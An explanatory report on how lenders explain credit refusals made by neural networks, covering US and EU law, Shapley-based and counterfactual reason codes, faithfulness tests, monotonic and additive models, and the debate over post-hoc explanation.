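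The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators undertake not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers a network that only scores loans, but not generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). According to the OCC's bulletin, a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI, will follow.

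A bank that buys its model from a vendor must still send accurate reasons to the people it refuses, so it depends on the vendor for an explanation it may be unable to check. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology, but they still regard it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and performance.

### A ten-euro phone contract in Vienna

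The leading European Union case on explaining credit scores began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

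The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient in 2019, but the company added nothing, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. The second court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to provide.

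The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Complexity does not excuse the company from giving one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had taken the same position on complexity in its 2022 circular, which it withdrew less than three months after this judgment.

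To explain a credit decision, a lender must provide more than a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. A list of a neural network's weights or a replay of its arithmetic, the two things a lender can most easily produce, is therefore not enough.

The judges suggested another approach. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation, and the lender could give B two:

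- With one missed payment instead of three, you would have got the loan.
- With debts 10% lower, you would have got the loan.

Both are true of the example network, which gives scores of 1 and 0.3 in those cases. The Swiss banking law centre CDBF, in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, considers this a good method. It suits networks because the lender can find such changes by running the model, without explaining what any weight does. However, the judges left the decision in CK's case to the Austrian court and did not rule that counterfactuals are always enough. B's two statements are accurate, but calling them the principles the network applied overstates what they show.

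The judges rejected the Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise trade secrets. A company that wants to protect its formula must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

### The AI Act's documents and logs

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that develop or use credit models. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Developers of a high-risk system must document its general logic, their main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the tests. The system must also record events automatically while in use, and companies must normally keep these logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't list what each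 log entry must contain for credit scoring. A lender who wants to replay B's refusal later should log B's inputs and the version of the weights.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for a group of systems that, according to the law firm Cobalt, includes creditworthiness assessment. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies and procedures as the reasons. The GDPR right that CK relied on already applies.

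Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a type of system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without further obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Lenders that retrain their models will need to know whether regulators count new weights as a significant design change.

### What each audience needs

B needs information to act on. Suppose the lender's records show three missed payments, but B has missed fewer. A US notice that gives missed payments as a reason would prompt B to check the records. From the counterfactual, B could also learn whether the error changed the decision, since B would still be refused with two missed payments but would get the loan with one.

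An examiner wants to know how well the network predicts repayment across all the bank's borrowers, where it predicts badly, and whether the bank has noticed. B's case is only one of many in that evidence, so the bank could satisfy the examiner on every point and still have sent B the wrong reason for its decision.

A court may have to decide whether the explanation is true, as CK's case shows. An expert witness would then need the nine weights, even though they would be useless to B, and the inputs recorded at the time. If the lender had given missed payments as its only reason, the expert could rerun the network with B's debts reduced by a tenth, see the refusal change to an approval, and ask why the notice didn't mention debt.

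## Computing the reasons for a refusal from a network's score

The example network outputs only a score, 0, for applicant B, so the lender has to work out the reasons for the refusal. Subtraction is enough to do this with a points scorecard, but with a network the lender must first choose a method, and that choice can determine which reason it gives B.

### Points lost on a scorecard

Suppose the lender used this invented scorecard and approved anyone with at least 90 points:

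| Factor | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Up to half a year's income | 60 |
| | Above that, up to one and a half years' income | 40 |
| | More | 0 |
| Missed payments | None | 75 |
| | 1 | 60 |
| | 2 | 40 |
| | 3 or more | 0 |

B owes one year's income and has missed three payments, for a score of 40 points. B fell 20 points short of the maximum for debt and 75 short for missed payments, so the lender would list missed payments first on the notice, using a reason code such as "number of missed payments".

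The order of the reasons can depend on what the applicant's points are compared with. Someone with B's debt and two missed payments earns 40 points for each factor. That is 20 points below the maximum for debt and 35 below the maximum for missed payments, so missed payments are listed first. If people who only just passed averaged 55 points for debt and 50 for missed payments, the same applicant would be 15 points below them on debt and 10 below them on missed payments, so debt would be listed first.

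Whichever comparison the lender picks, the points lost on one factor don't depend on the other. The same is true of any model that adds up a separate term for each input, as Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo point out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The rest of their paper deals with models where this isn't true.

Lenders then translate the factors into reason codes. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, explains that lenders often group related inputs before this step, even with logistic regression. Broad codes are easier for applicants to understand and reveal less about the lender's strategy, but they are less detailed. More detail is lost when a model has hundreds of inputs and the notice has room for about four reasons.

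### Dividing a score between two inputs

To divide the network's score, the lender can compare B with a reference applicant, called the baseline, and ask how much of the difference comes from each input. If the baseline has no debt and no missed payments, there are four scores to look at:

| | No missed payments | 3 missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| No debt | 3 | 3 |
| Debt of one year's income | 3 | 0 |

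B scores 3 points less than the baseline. If the lender starts from the baseline and adds B's debt first, the score stays at 3, and adding the missed payments then lowers it to 0. If the lender adds the missed payments first, the score also stays at 3, and adding the debt lowers it to 0. The full drop is attributed to whichever input is added second, and nothing in B's application favours either order.

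The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this kind of problem in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. It averages over every possible order:

```
share of input k = sum over all S of
    |S|! * (n - |S| - 1)! / n!  *  [ v(S with k) - v(S) ]
```

Here n is the number of inputs, and S stands for each possible group of inputs that leaves out k (including the empty group). The term v(S) is the score of an applicant who has B's values for the inputs in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. With two inputs, there are two orders, so each fraction is one half:

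```
debt:             1/2 * (3 - 3) + 1/2 * (0 - 3) = -1.5
missed payments:  1/2 * (3 - 3) + 1/2 * (0 - 3) = -1.5
```

The shares add up to the 3 points B lost. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that inputs with identical effects get identical shares. Yet each input's share, −1.5, doesn't match the effect of changing that input alone. Adding either one to the baseline doesn't lower the score, and removing either one from B's application raises the score by 3.

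An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of the applicant's and the baseline's inputs, which means 4 scores for two inputs but more than a billion for 30. Nair and colleagues show a shortcut for models whose inputs interact only in pairs, which would reduce the work for 30 inputs to 1,740 calculations. For larger models, lenders mostly rely on approximations from software such as SHAP, which averages over many applicants from the data instead of using one baseline.

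### Three accounts of one refusal

If the baseline is now applicant A, who has the same debt as B and one missed payment, there is only 1 point to divide, because A scores 1 and B scores 0. Debt gets none of it because both applicants owe the same, so missed payments get the full −1.

A counterfactual explanation needs no baseline. As before, B would have got the loan with a tenth less debt (a score of 0.3), but not with one fewer missed payment.

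| Method | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, baseline with no debt or missed payments | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley, baseline A | 0 | −1 |
| Counterfactual with a small change | A tenth less is enough | One fewer makes no difference |

B could therefore get a notice that lists both factors equally, only missed payments, or only debt as the reason for refusal. The numbers in the table are all correct, but they differ because one compares B with someone who has a clean file, another with someone equally indebted, and the third with B's own near future. An engineer could not learn from the nine weights which comparison the lender should make.

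Another popular tool, LIME, scores slightly altered copies of the applicant and fits a simple linear formula to the results. In a small enough neighbourhood of B, both hidden units stay above zero and the network's score is exactly 3 − 3·x1, so LIME's formula would depend only on debt. A wider neighbourhood would include copies with one missed payment, and the formula would then depend on missed payments too. Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for explaining refusals when the nearest linear formula doesn't hold all the way from the refused applicant to the approved one.

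### A bank's procedure for ranking reasons

The method that Nair and colleagues propose for refusal notices is called baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. The bank takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Take the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference applicant's. The researchers prefer to measure it in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, because credit models usually work on that scale.
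3. Divide the difference among the inputs, or among groups of related inputs, with Shapley's formula.
4. Name the factors with the largest harmful shares.

The procedure works with any reference applicant, and Nair and colleagues discuss several. A common choice is someone with the best or nearly the best value for every input, like the baseline with no debt and no missed payments. They think a middling profile is more reasonable. If the middling applicant owed half a year's income and had missed one payment, B would get −1.75 for debt and −1.25 for missed payments in the example network, so debt would be the first reason for refusal.

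The reference can also be the closest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Someone with B's three missed payments and a debt of 0.9 is close to that point. When B is compared with this person, debt gets −0.3 and missed payments get 0. Nair and colleagues caution that the approval line is itself an estimate from data, and that a bank may struggle to explain to customers why each had a different reference.

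A bank can also average over several approved applicants, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes, but it still has to choose which applicants to include and how much weight to give each. If it averages only A and the person with a debt of 0.9, missed payments come first whenever A has more than about 23% of the weight. According to the paper, shares can add up exactly to the score difference even when the bank has chosen unsuitable references.

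According to the same paper, if the bank groups inputs, it can't tell from a harmful share for revolving credit whether the applicant's balance was too high, the limit was too low, or too much of the limit was already in use. The bank also can't generally get the group's share by adding up its members' shares, because the Shapley calculation for whole groups uses different mixtures.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

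An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model did for a particular input. Researchers have proposed many tests for this, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the tests can contradict each other. Three of them are easy to try on B, using the baseline with no debt and no missed payments:

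- Comprehensiveness: replace the factors named in the explanation with the baseline's values, and see how much support for the decision disappears. If the notice names only debt, B's score rises from 0 to 3 and the refusal vanishes, which is the best possible result.
- Sufficiency: keep only the named factors and replace everything else. If the notice names only debt, the score again rises to 3, so debt alone doesn't support the refusal at all. This is the worst possible result.
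- Infidelity: use the shares to predict how the score will change when inputs change, and measure the squared error. The Shapley share predicts that removing B's debt will add 1.5 points, but it adds 3.

An explanation that gave each factor −3 would predict both of these single changes correctly, but its shares would add up to −6, twice what B lost.

Shanklin and colleagues also construct a score with four inputs for which a different one of three explanations does best on each test. They measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency using the two inputs ranked highest in each explanation.

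| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that two of these tests measure different things and are not simply bad measurements. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form that specifies which inputs to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The tests differ in these choices even when every calculation is exact.

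Their explanation is that a list of factors makes a definite claim only once somebody decides how to read it. "Debt" could mean that the refusal depended on B's debt, which is true, or that B's debt was enough to cause it, which is false. On this view, nobody can say which test is right in general, but the purpose of an explanation can rule out some tests.

### What a refusal notice settles

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure. They first show that choosing the factors with the largest B-Shap shares itself amounts to a faithfulness test. They then ask which of its choices the rules and purposes of US refusal notices support.

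There is good support for using an applicant close to the approval line as the baseline. The notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, and one of the two methods in the official comments on Regulation B compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also supposed to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with somebody far above the line is a poor way to do this. The procedure allows a baseline close to the line, although the Wells Fargo researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

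This argument counts against the baseline with no debt and no missed payments, but it doesn't settle B's case. A is the nearest approved applicant with B's debt, while the person with a debt of 0.9 has B's missed payments and is close to the line. Both are reasonable neighbours to compare B with, but they lead to opposite reasons for the refusal.

The rules leave open how to treat factors that count against an applicant only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, while neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. B-Shap assigns 2 each to short history and heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove the whole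 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the entry for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in another. Suppose a model applies a single penalty if an applicant has either or both of two problems. For an applicant with both, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement for B-Shap's ranking, but they ask lenders who use it to justify relying on its division of joint effects to decide what to tell applicants.

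### How explanation tools did on credit data

Blattner and colleagues tested tools from five companies, along with four open-source tools, for explaining credit refusals. They trained four credit models, including a logistic regression, a small neural network and a large one with hundreds of inputs, on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They picked 3,000 applicants whom one of the models would have refused. Each tool had to identify four inputs that drove each refusal.

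Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers compared the tools with randomly chosen inputs. In one test, they looked for other applicants with similar values for the four named inputs and checked whether the model refused them too. In another, they improved the four inputs and checked how many of the refused applicants would now get approval. These are the averages for the complex models:

| Inputs named by | Similar applicants approved (lower is better) | Refusals reversed by improving the four inputs |
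|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful shares | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% |

So the better tools found inputs that were linked to refusal, while LIME did little better than chance. Even the 4% approval rate doesn't prove that the model relied on those exact inputs, because people who match on four bad entries in a credit file tend to be similar in other ways. Two versions of SHAP that ignored whether an input's share of the score hurt the applicant did worse, with up to 24% of similar applicants approved. Their rankings can include inputs that counted in the applicant's favour.

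The tools often gave different reasons. For the complex models, two tools that used SHAP's largest harmful shares each selected four inputs, of which an average of 1.8 matched. Sorting the inputs into 14 broad categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, raised the average to 2.25. Blattner and colleagues regard much of the disagreement as a matter of detail, since one tool may select 30-day delinquencies and another 60-day ones. That view is reasonable for notices that use broad reason codes, but the tools still differed on nearly half of the categories they selected.

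The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the large neural network, their suggestions worked for an average of 27% of applicants. The most successful tool's suggestions worked for 73%, but it suggested an average of 538 changes per person. For about 35% of applicants, the changes a company suggested involved none of the inputs in the four reasons it had given for the refusal. The mismatch in B's case, where the score difference from A points to missed payments but the easiest remedy is less debt, therefore also occurs in larger networks.

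These research models were less refined than a bank's own, and the credit bureau hid some of the input names, so nobody could test the final step of choosing reason codes. Many refused applicants were also far from approval, which makes a short list of remedies harder to find.

A smaller study found a similar split between SHAP and LIME. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from several tree-based models and a neural network, using a public file of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall but ordered them differently, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. Income also counted for some applicants and against others, with the more common direction covering only 53% of the 100 cases they examined.

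### Choosing a convenient explanation

A dishonest lender could also fool these tools. SHAP and LIME analyse a model by having it score made-up applicants, many of whom look unlike any real person, such as one with a student's age and a pensioner's credit history. Pratama and Tseng note that an adversary can exploit this to deceive both methods. For example, the lender could add a filter that recognises made-up applicants and scores them with a harmless formula, while real applicants get a score that depends on their postcode. The tool would then describe the harmless formula. An investigator would have a better chance of noticing by comparing the lender's decisions on real applicants who are alike except for where they live.

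A lender that may choose the baseline after seeing the result can avoid giving a particular reason without using a filter. It can compare B with A to avoid discussing B's debt, or with the person whose debt is 0.9 to avoid discussing missed payments. An auditor who repeated either calculation would get the same answer as the lender. Shanklin and colleagues cite an earlier warning that this kind of ambiguity lets companies select explanations that are difficult to contest. A lender can reduce the temptation by fixing the rule for choosing baselines before any applications arrive and recording it with the model.

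### Language models that write the reasons

Some researchers have proposed asking a language model to turn these numbers into readable text. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 past loans from the online lender LendingClub. The credit models were a logistic regression and a tree-based model, each with 24 inputs. The language models returned ranked lists of inputs rather than prose.

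When the prompt included the correct ranking, the language models copied it perfectly in 2,999 of 3,000 attempts. The exception changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in the name of an input. When the prompt gave only the applicant's details and the predicted chance of default, the language models had to work out the four most important inputs themselves:

| Prompt | All four right | None right |
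|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 of 2,994 | 1,489 of 2,994 |
| Two worked examples | 21 of 3,000 | 588 of 3,000 |

Without examples, Claude and Gemini got about 6% and 7% right for the logistic regression, worse than the 17% average expected from picking four of the 24 inputs at random. Part of the mismatch may come from the answer key. Geng and colleagues made the key for that model by multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value for that input, which amounts to a baseline of zero for every input. Another baseline could have produced a different key.

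Stronger language models have appeared since, but they would face the same obstacle because the prompt describes the applicant and the predicted risk, not how the credit model calculates that risk. A language model can make a plausible guess from what it has learned about lending in general, and the guess may be good financial advice, but the credit model could have used quite different inputs.

Pratama and Tseng gave Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, the four main factors behind a score, with the direction of each, and asked it for a two- or three-sentence explanation. In the case they checked, an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the chance of default at 94%. Phi-2's explanation listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and loan purpose as the reasons for the high risk. According to the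 attributions, only one of these, renting a home, had raised the risk, and the other three had lowered it. The explanation left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor.

So one of the four statements matched. The researchers audited only one narrative, so their study doesn't measure how often such errors occur. Phi-2 is also much smaller than current models. Their proposed safeguard would be useful with any language model. A program checks that the text names only factors from the supplied list, gives the right direction for each and includes the largest. If the text fails, the lender sends a fixed template. For an ordinary refusal notice, a lender could start with the template, since a lookup table can turn "missed payments" into a reason code without risk of reversing its meaning.

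### Is a useful and consistent notice enough?

Since no single method gives the true reasons, a lender might argue that faithfulness is the wrong standard. It could instead pick one reasonable method, apply it to every applicant and make sure the notices help them. US rules offer some support for this, since they allow more than one method for choosing reasons.

But a lender can easily give consistent reasons that are false. It could send "number of missed payments" to everyone it refuses, including people who have never missed one. Reasons can also be useful without being accurate. B might benefit from advice about a factor the network doesn't score, but under the official comments, that factor doesn't count as a reason for the refusal.

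The comments also forbid leaving out a principal reason, which a notice listing only the most useful changes would risk doing. In the FinRegLab study, the suggested changes and the stated reasons had no input in common for about a third of the applicants, though the true conflict may be smaller because the study counted closely related inputs as different. Notices are also meant to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues quote the US Senate's 1976 report on the law, in which the Senate expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions. Notices would serve this purpose less well if lenders could give any useful reason instead of the real one.

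The duty to name scored factors also has a weakness. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, an applicant's previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, while the loan's grade ranked second. They explain that the grade already reflects credit history. A notice that gave "loan grade" as the reason would accurately describe the model's decision, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that an old default had contributed to the grade.

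Usefulness and consistency are better suited to choosing among methods that are already faithful. For instance, a lender guided by them would use a baseline near the approval line and pick it by the same rule every time. In B's case, the lender can avoid ranking the two factors by naming both, since the network uses no others and improving either one enough would have got B the loan. A lender whose network has hundreds of inputs can't name them all, because the comments discourage giving more than four reasons.

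## Building readable rules into a network, or recovering them afterwards

Applicant B's refusal had several defensible explanations, partly because h2 adds back some of the points that h1 subtracts. Developers can prevent this kind of offsetting during training, or they can train the network without that restriction and then search it for rules that people can read. Equifax and FICO promote the first approach for credit scoring. Only the second is possible for an existing network that nobody wants to replace.

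### Removing paths that push the wrong way

Equifax's NeuroDecision is a monotonic network, which means that its score never moves the wrong way when one input gets worse. To achieve this, Equifax looks at every path from an input through the hidden units to the score, and multiplies the weights along it. The sign of the product shows which way that path pushes the score. More debt or more missed payments should never raise a credit score, so in the example network a positive product is wrong:

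| Path | Product of weights | Effect of a worse input |
|---|---|---|
| Debt → h1 → score | 2 × −2 = −4 | lowers the score |
| Missed payments → h1 → score | 1 × −2 = −2 | lowers the score |
| Debt → h2 → score | 1 × 1 = 1 | raises the score |
| Missed payments → h2 → score | 2 × 1 = 2 | raises the score |

Miller explains that NeuroDecision's training penalizes wrong-way paths, and that a network without any such paths must be monotonic. FICO's *Trusted AI* describes a similar constraint: the software restricts the signs of the weights and reassesses each hidden unit after every round of training.

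Both paths through h2 push the wrong way, so the constraint would remove h2 and leave a score of 3 − 2·h1. (Real training would also readjust h1, but keeping its weights makes the comparison easier.) Applicant A still scores 1, while B drops from 0 to −3. The Shapley shares change too:

| Baseline | Debt and missed payments, with h2 | Debt and missed payments, without h2 |
|---|---|---|
| No debt or missed payments | −1.5 and −1.5 | −2 and −4 |
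| Applicant A | 0 and −1 | 0 and −4 |

Missed payments now come first under both baselines, but the choice of baseline can still matter. Someone with three missed payments and a debt of 0.2 would score 0.2 and get the loan. If the lender compared B with that person, debt would account for the whole difference.

The original example network was already monotonic. Its score never rises when debt or missed payments increase, because h1 always subtracts at least as much as h2 adds. Equifax's path rule is therefore stricter than monotonicity requires, but developers can check it by looking at signs, without working out how the paths combine. A formal proof can establish monotonicity without removing any paths. Requiring monotonicity alone would not have ruled out the exception for people with small debts, since the network already met that requirement. A lender could require that extra missed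 payments never raise the score, confirm that the network complies, and still approve someone with ten missed payments.

The path rule also limits the shapes a network can learn. Tan (2026) points out in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* that sign constraints confine networks with certain kinds of hidden unit, including those in the example network, to convex shapes. Once h2 is removed, each further missed payment must count against the applicant at least as much as the one before. If the tenth missed payment matters less than the second, the lender needs a different kind of hidden unit, such as the one Tan uses, whose output levels off at both ends.

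Somebody also has to decide whether increasing each input should raise or lower the score, and some inputs can do either. Miller gives the example of credit card utilisation, the share of a card's limit that the customer is using. Default rates are lowest at around 10% and rise on either side, so Equifax splits the variable in two at that point. A person writes down each of these decisions as a requirement, such as "more missed payments must never raise the score", and a reviewer can check every path against it.

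Equifax makes larger claims for the method. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues compared the company's constrained network with an unconstrained one for subprime car loans. The unconstrained network gave people higher scores the more money they had past due. They conclude that with a properly constrained model, a consumer who acts on the reasons given will always see their score improve. But monotonicity alone guarantees only that the score won't fall. The example network is monotonic, and B gains nothing by going from three missed payments to two.

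### Hidden units with a written reason

FICO's 2025 design makes hidden units easier to describe. Nalborski proposes connecting each unit to only two or three inputs. FICO sorts each input's effect on the unit into three states, roughly low, typical and high, and someone writes a reason for every combination. For a unit that combines debt collections with the age of the credit record, one reason is "High # of collections >= $500 and low credit age".

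The limit on inputs keeps this task manageable. Two inputs with three states each give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, three inputs give 27, and six would give 729, which Nalborski considers too many for any person to write reasons for. Training also favors solutions in which a few hidden units, typically three or four, dominate each score. The software then looks up the reasons for those units and puts them in the explanation.

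Nalborski says this produces reasons that people can trace and read, but gives no accuracy figures for the design. A readable hidden unit can still affect the score in an odd way. The unit h2 has only two inputs, so it would satisfy FICO's limit, and in B's case its label might be "many missed payments". The label would correctly describe why h2 is active, but h2 raises B's score, which the label doesn't justify. A lender would need to constrain the direction of each effect as well as the number of inputs.

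### One curve per input

An additive model goes further and gives each input its own separate term:

```
score = constant + f1(debt) + f2(missed payments)
```

The developers can plot each f as a curve, so a reviewer can read off how many points an applicant loses for a debt equal to one year's income. As with a scorecard, every applicant with that debt loses the same number of points.

One popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns its curves with small decision trees. It slightly improves the curve for one input at a time, cycling through the inputs thousands of times. Each curve can instead be a small neural network, and Tan mentions researchers who have built monotonic models of this kind for credit.

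No additive model can reproduce the example network, because the effect of debt depends on missed payments. Raising debt from zero to one year's income doesn't change the score for someone with no missed payments, but lowers it by 3 points for someone with three. Developers can capture this by adding terms for pairs of inputs, which they can plot as surfaces.

These pair terms are harder to interpret. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained an explainable boosting machine on loans from LendingClub. The separate curves made sense, with larger loans raising the predicted risk and higher incomes lowering it. But the pair term, taken alone, ranked people with high incomes and small loans as riskier than people with low incomes and large loans. This looks absurd because a pair term is a correction to the two curves and has to be read with them,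 as h2 does with h1. Adding nine pair terms improved one accuracy measure by only 0.4%, so Schwartz, Wang and Fang suggest that lenders may sometimes leave them out.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Researchers often measure credit models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On loans issued after the training period, Schwartz and colleagues' additive model scored 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost, a widely used model built from many decision trees, and 0.665 for logistic regression. They didn't tune the models extensively, so these differences are too small to establish which model is best, but the test showed no loss in AUC from using the additive model.

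The broadest independent test of monotonic constraints comes from Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*. Koklev trained tree-based models on five public datasets, with and without constraints, using three software libraries. These are the average costs:

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
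| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of default and what happened, so lower is better. The constraints barely hurt performance on the two largest datasets. They hurt it substantially on the Polish data, where Koklev constrained the most inputs, and the Brier score worsened far more than the ranking. The worse Brier score would matter to a lender that sets interest rates from predicted risk. The German test set had only 300 cases, too few to show whether the constraints hurt performance.

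Tan found a larger loss of accuracy from stricter rules on American Express data. A tree-based model with 188 unconstrained inputs scored 0.783 on the dataset's accuracy measure. Keeping only the 87 inputs with a clear direction, and constraining all of them, lowered the score by about 0.014. Using 15 constrained summaries of the data instead lowered it by about 0.090. Part of the loss comes from discarding inputs rather than from requiring monotonicity. The unconstrained model's score moved against the expected direction in 9% to 15% of the tests in which Tan increased an input.

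Independent figures for neural networks are harder to find, and most of the available figures come from Equifax. In a project with the Spanish bank Sabadell, supervised by the Bank of Spain, Equifax reported that NeuroDecision improved on logistic regression by 2.0% on later loans, compared with 1.9% for an unconstrained network. The constraint therefore did not reduce the network's advantage, but it reduced XGBoost's from 3.5% to 2.6%. Equifax says its constrained models always predicted better than logistic regression in this and several other projects. In Miller's earlier UK tests, NeuroDecision beat the existing scorecard on later prime loans but did worse on later subprime loans, scoring about 30.5 against 32.9 on a rescaled version of AUC. Miller warned that the subprime result might be unreliable.

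### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

If readable models lose so little accuracy, lenders may have no good reason to use opaque ones. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should build models people can understand instead of using a second model to explain a black box.

Rudin's central claim is that explanations recovered from a black box afterwards must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. If a simple model agrees with the black box for 90% of people, it misdescribes the other 10%, and users can't be sure which group they are in.

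A simple model that predicts a system's outputs well may still give a false account of how the system produced them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

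McBurnett and colleagues found the same problem in credit scoring. They fitted a logistic regression to stand in for a NeuroDecision network with the same 30 inputs. The stand-in's reason codes differed from the network's, in content or order, for 95% of the consumers evaluated. For one person, the network's main reason was the number of collections, while the stand-in's was bankcard utilisation, which wasn't among the network's top four. Equifax sells the network, and the 95% includes lists that differ only in order. Even so, a lender using the stand-in would have sent some people the wrong reasons.

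Rudin also calls it a myth that accurate models must be opaque, at least for tables of data with meaningful inputs. COMPAS, for example, is no more accurate than three short rules based on age and past crimes. The evidence from credit is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 3 to 5 AUC points, and Blattner and colleagues found that their more complex credit models generally did better than simple ones. But the simple model in such comparisons is often logistic regression, while Rudin asks whether the best readable model performs worse than an opaque one. The additive model did not perform worse on the LendingClub data.

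Defenders of after-the-fact explanations reply that an approximation can still be useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares these explanations to scientific models, which deliberately simplify the world but still help people understand it, provided scientists know where the simplifications fail and test the models' predictions. Even a readable credit model only approximates how borrowers behave. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions on chest X-rays when they could also see highlighted areas that had influenced its prediction. They also acknowledge studies in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse.

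This reply is more convincing for a doctor, who can overrule the system, than for an applicant who was refused credit. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) observes that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself.

An explanation can be true without reproducing the whole network. "With debts 10% lower, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the example network. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to simple models meant to describe a complicated one everywhere, not to a limited statement that the lender has checked by running the network. However, several limited statements can be true of the same decision, and the lender can choose which to give.

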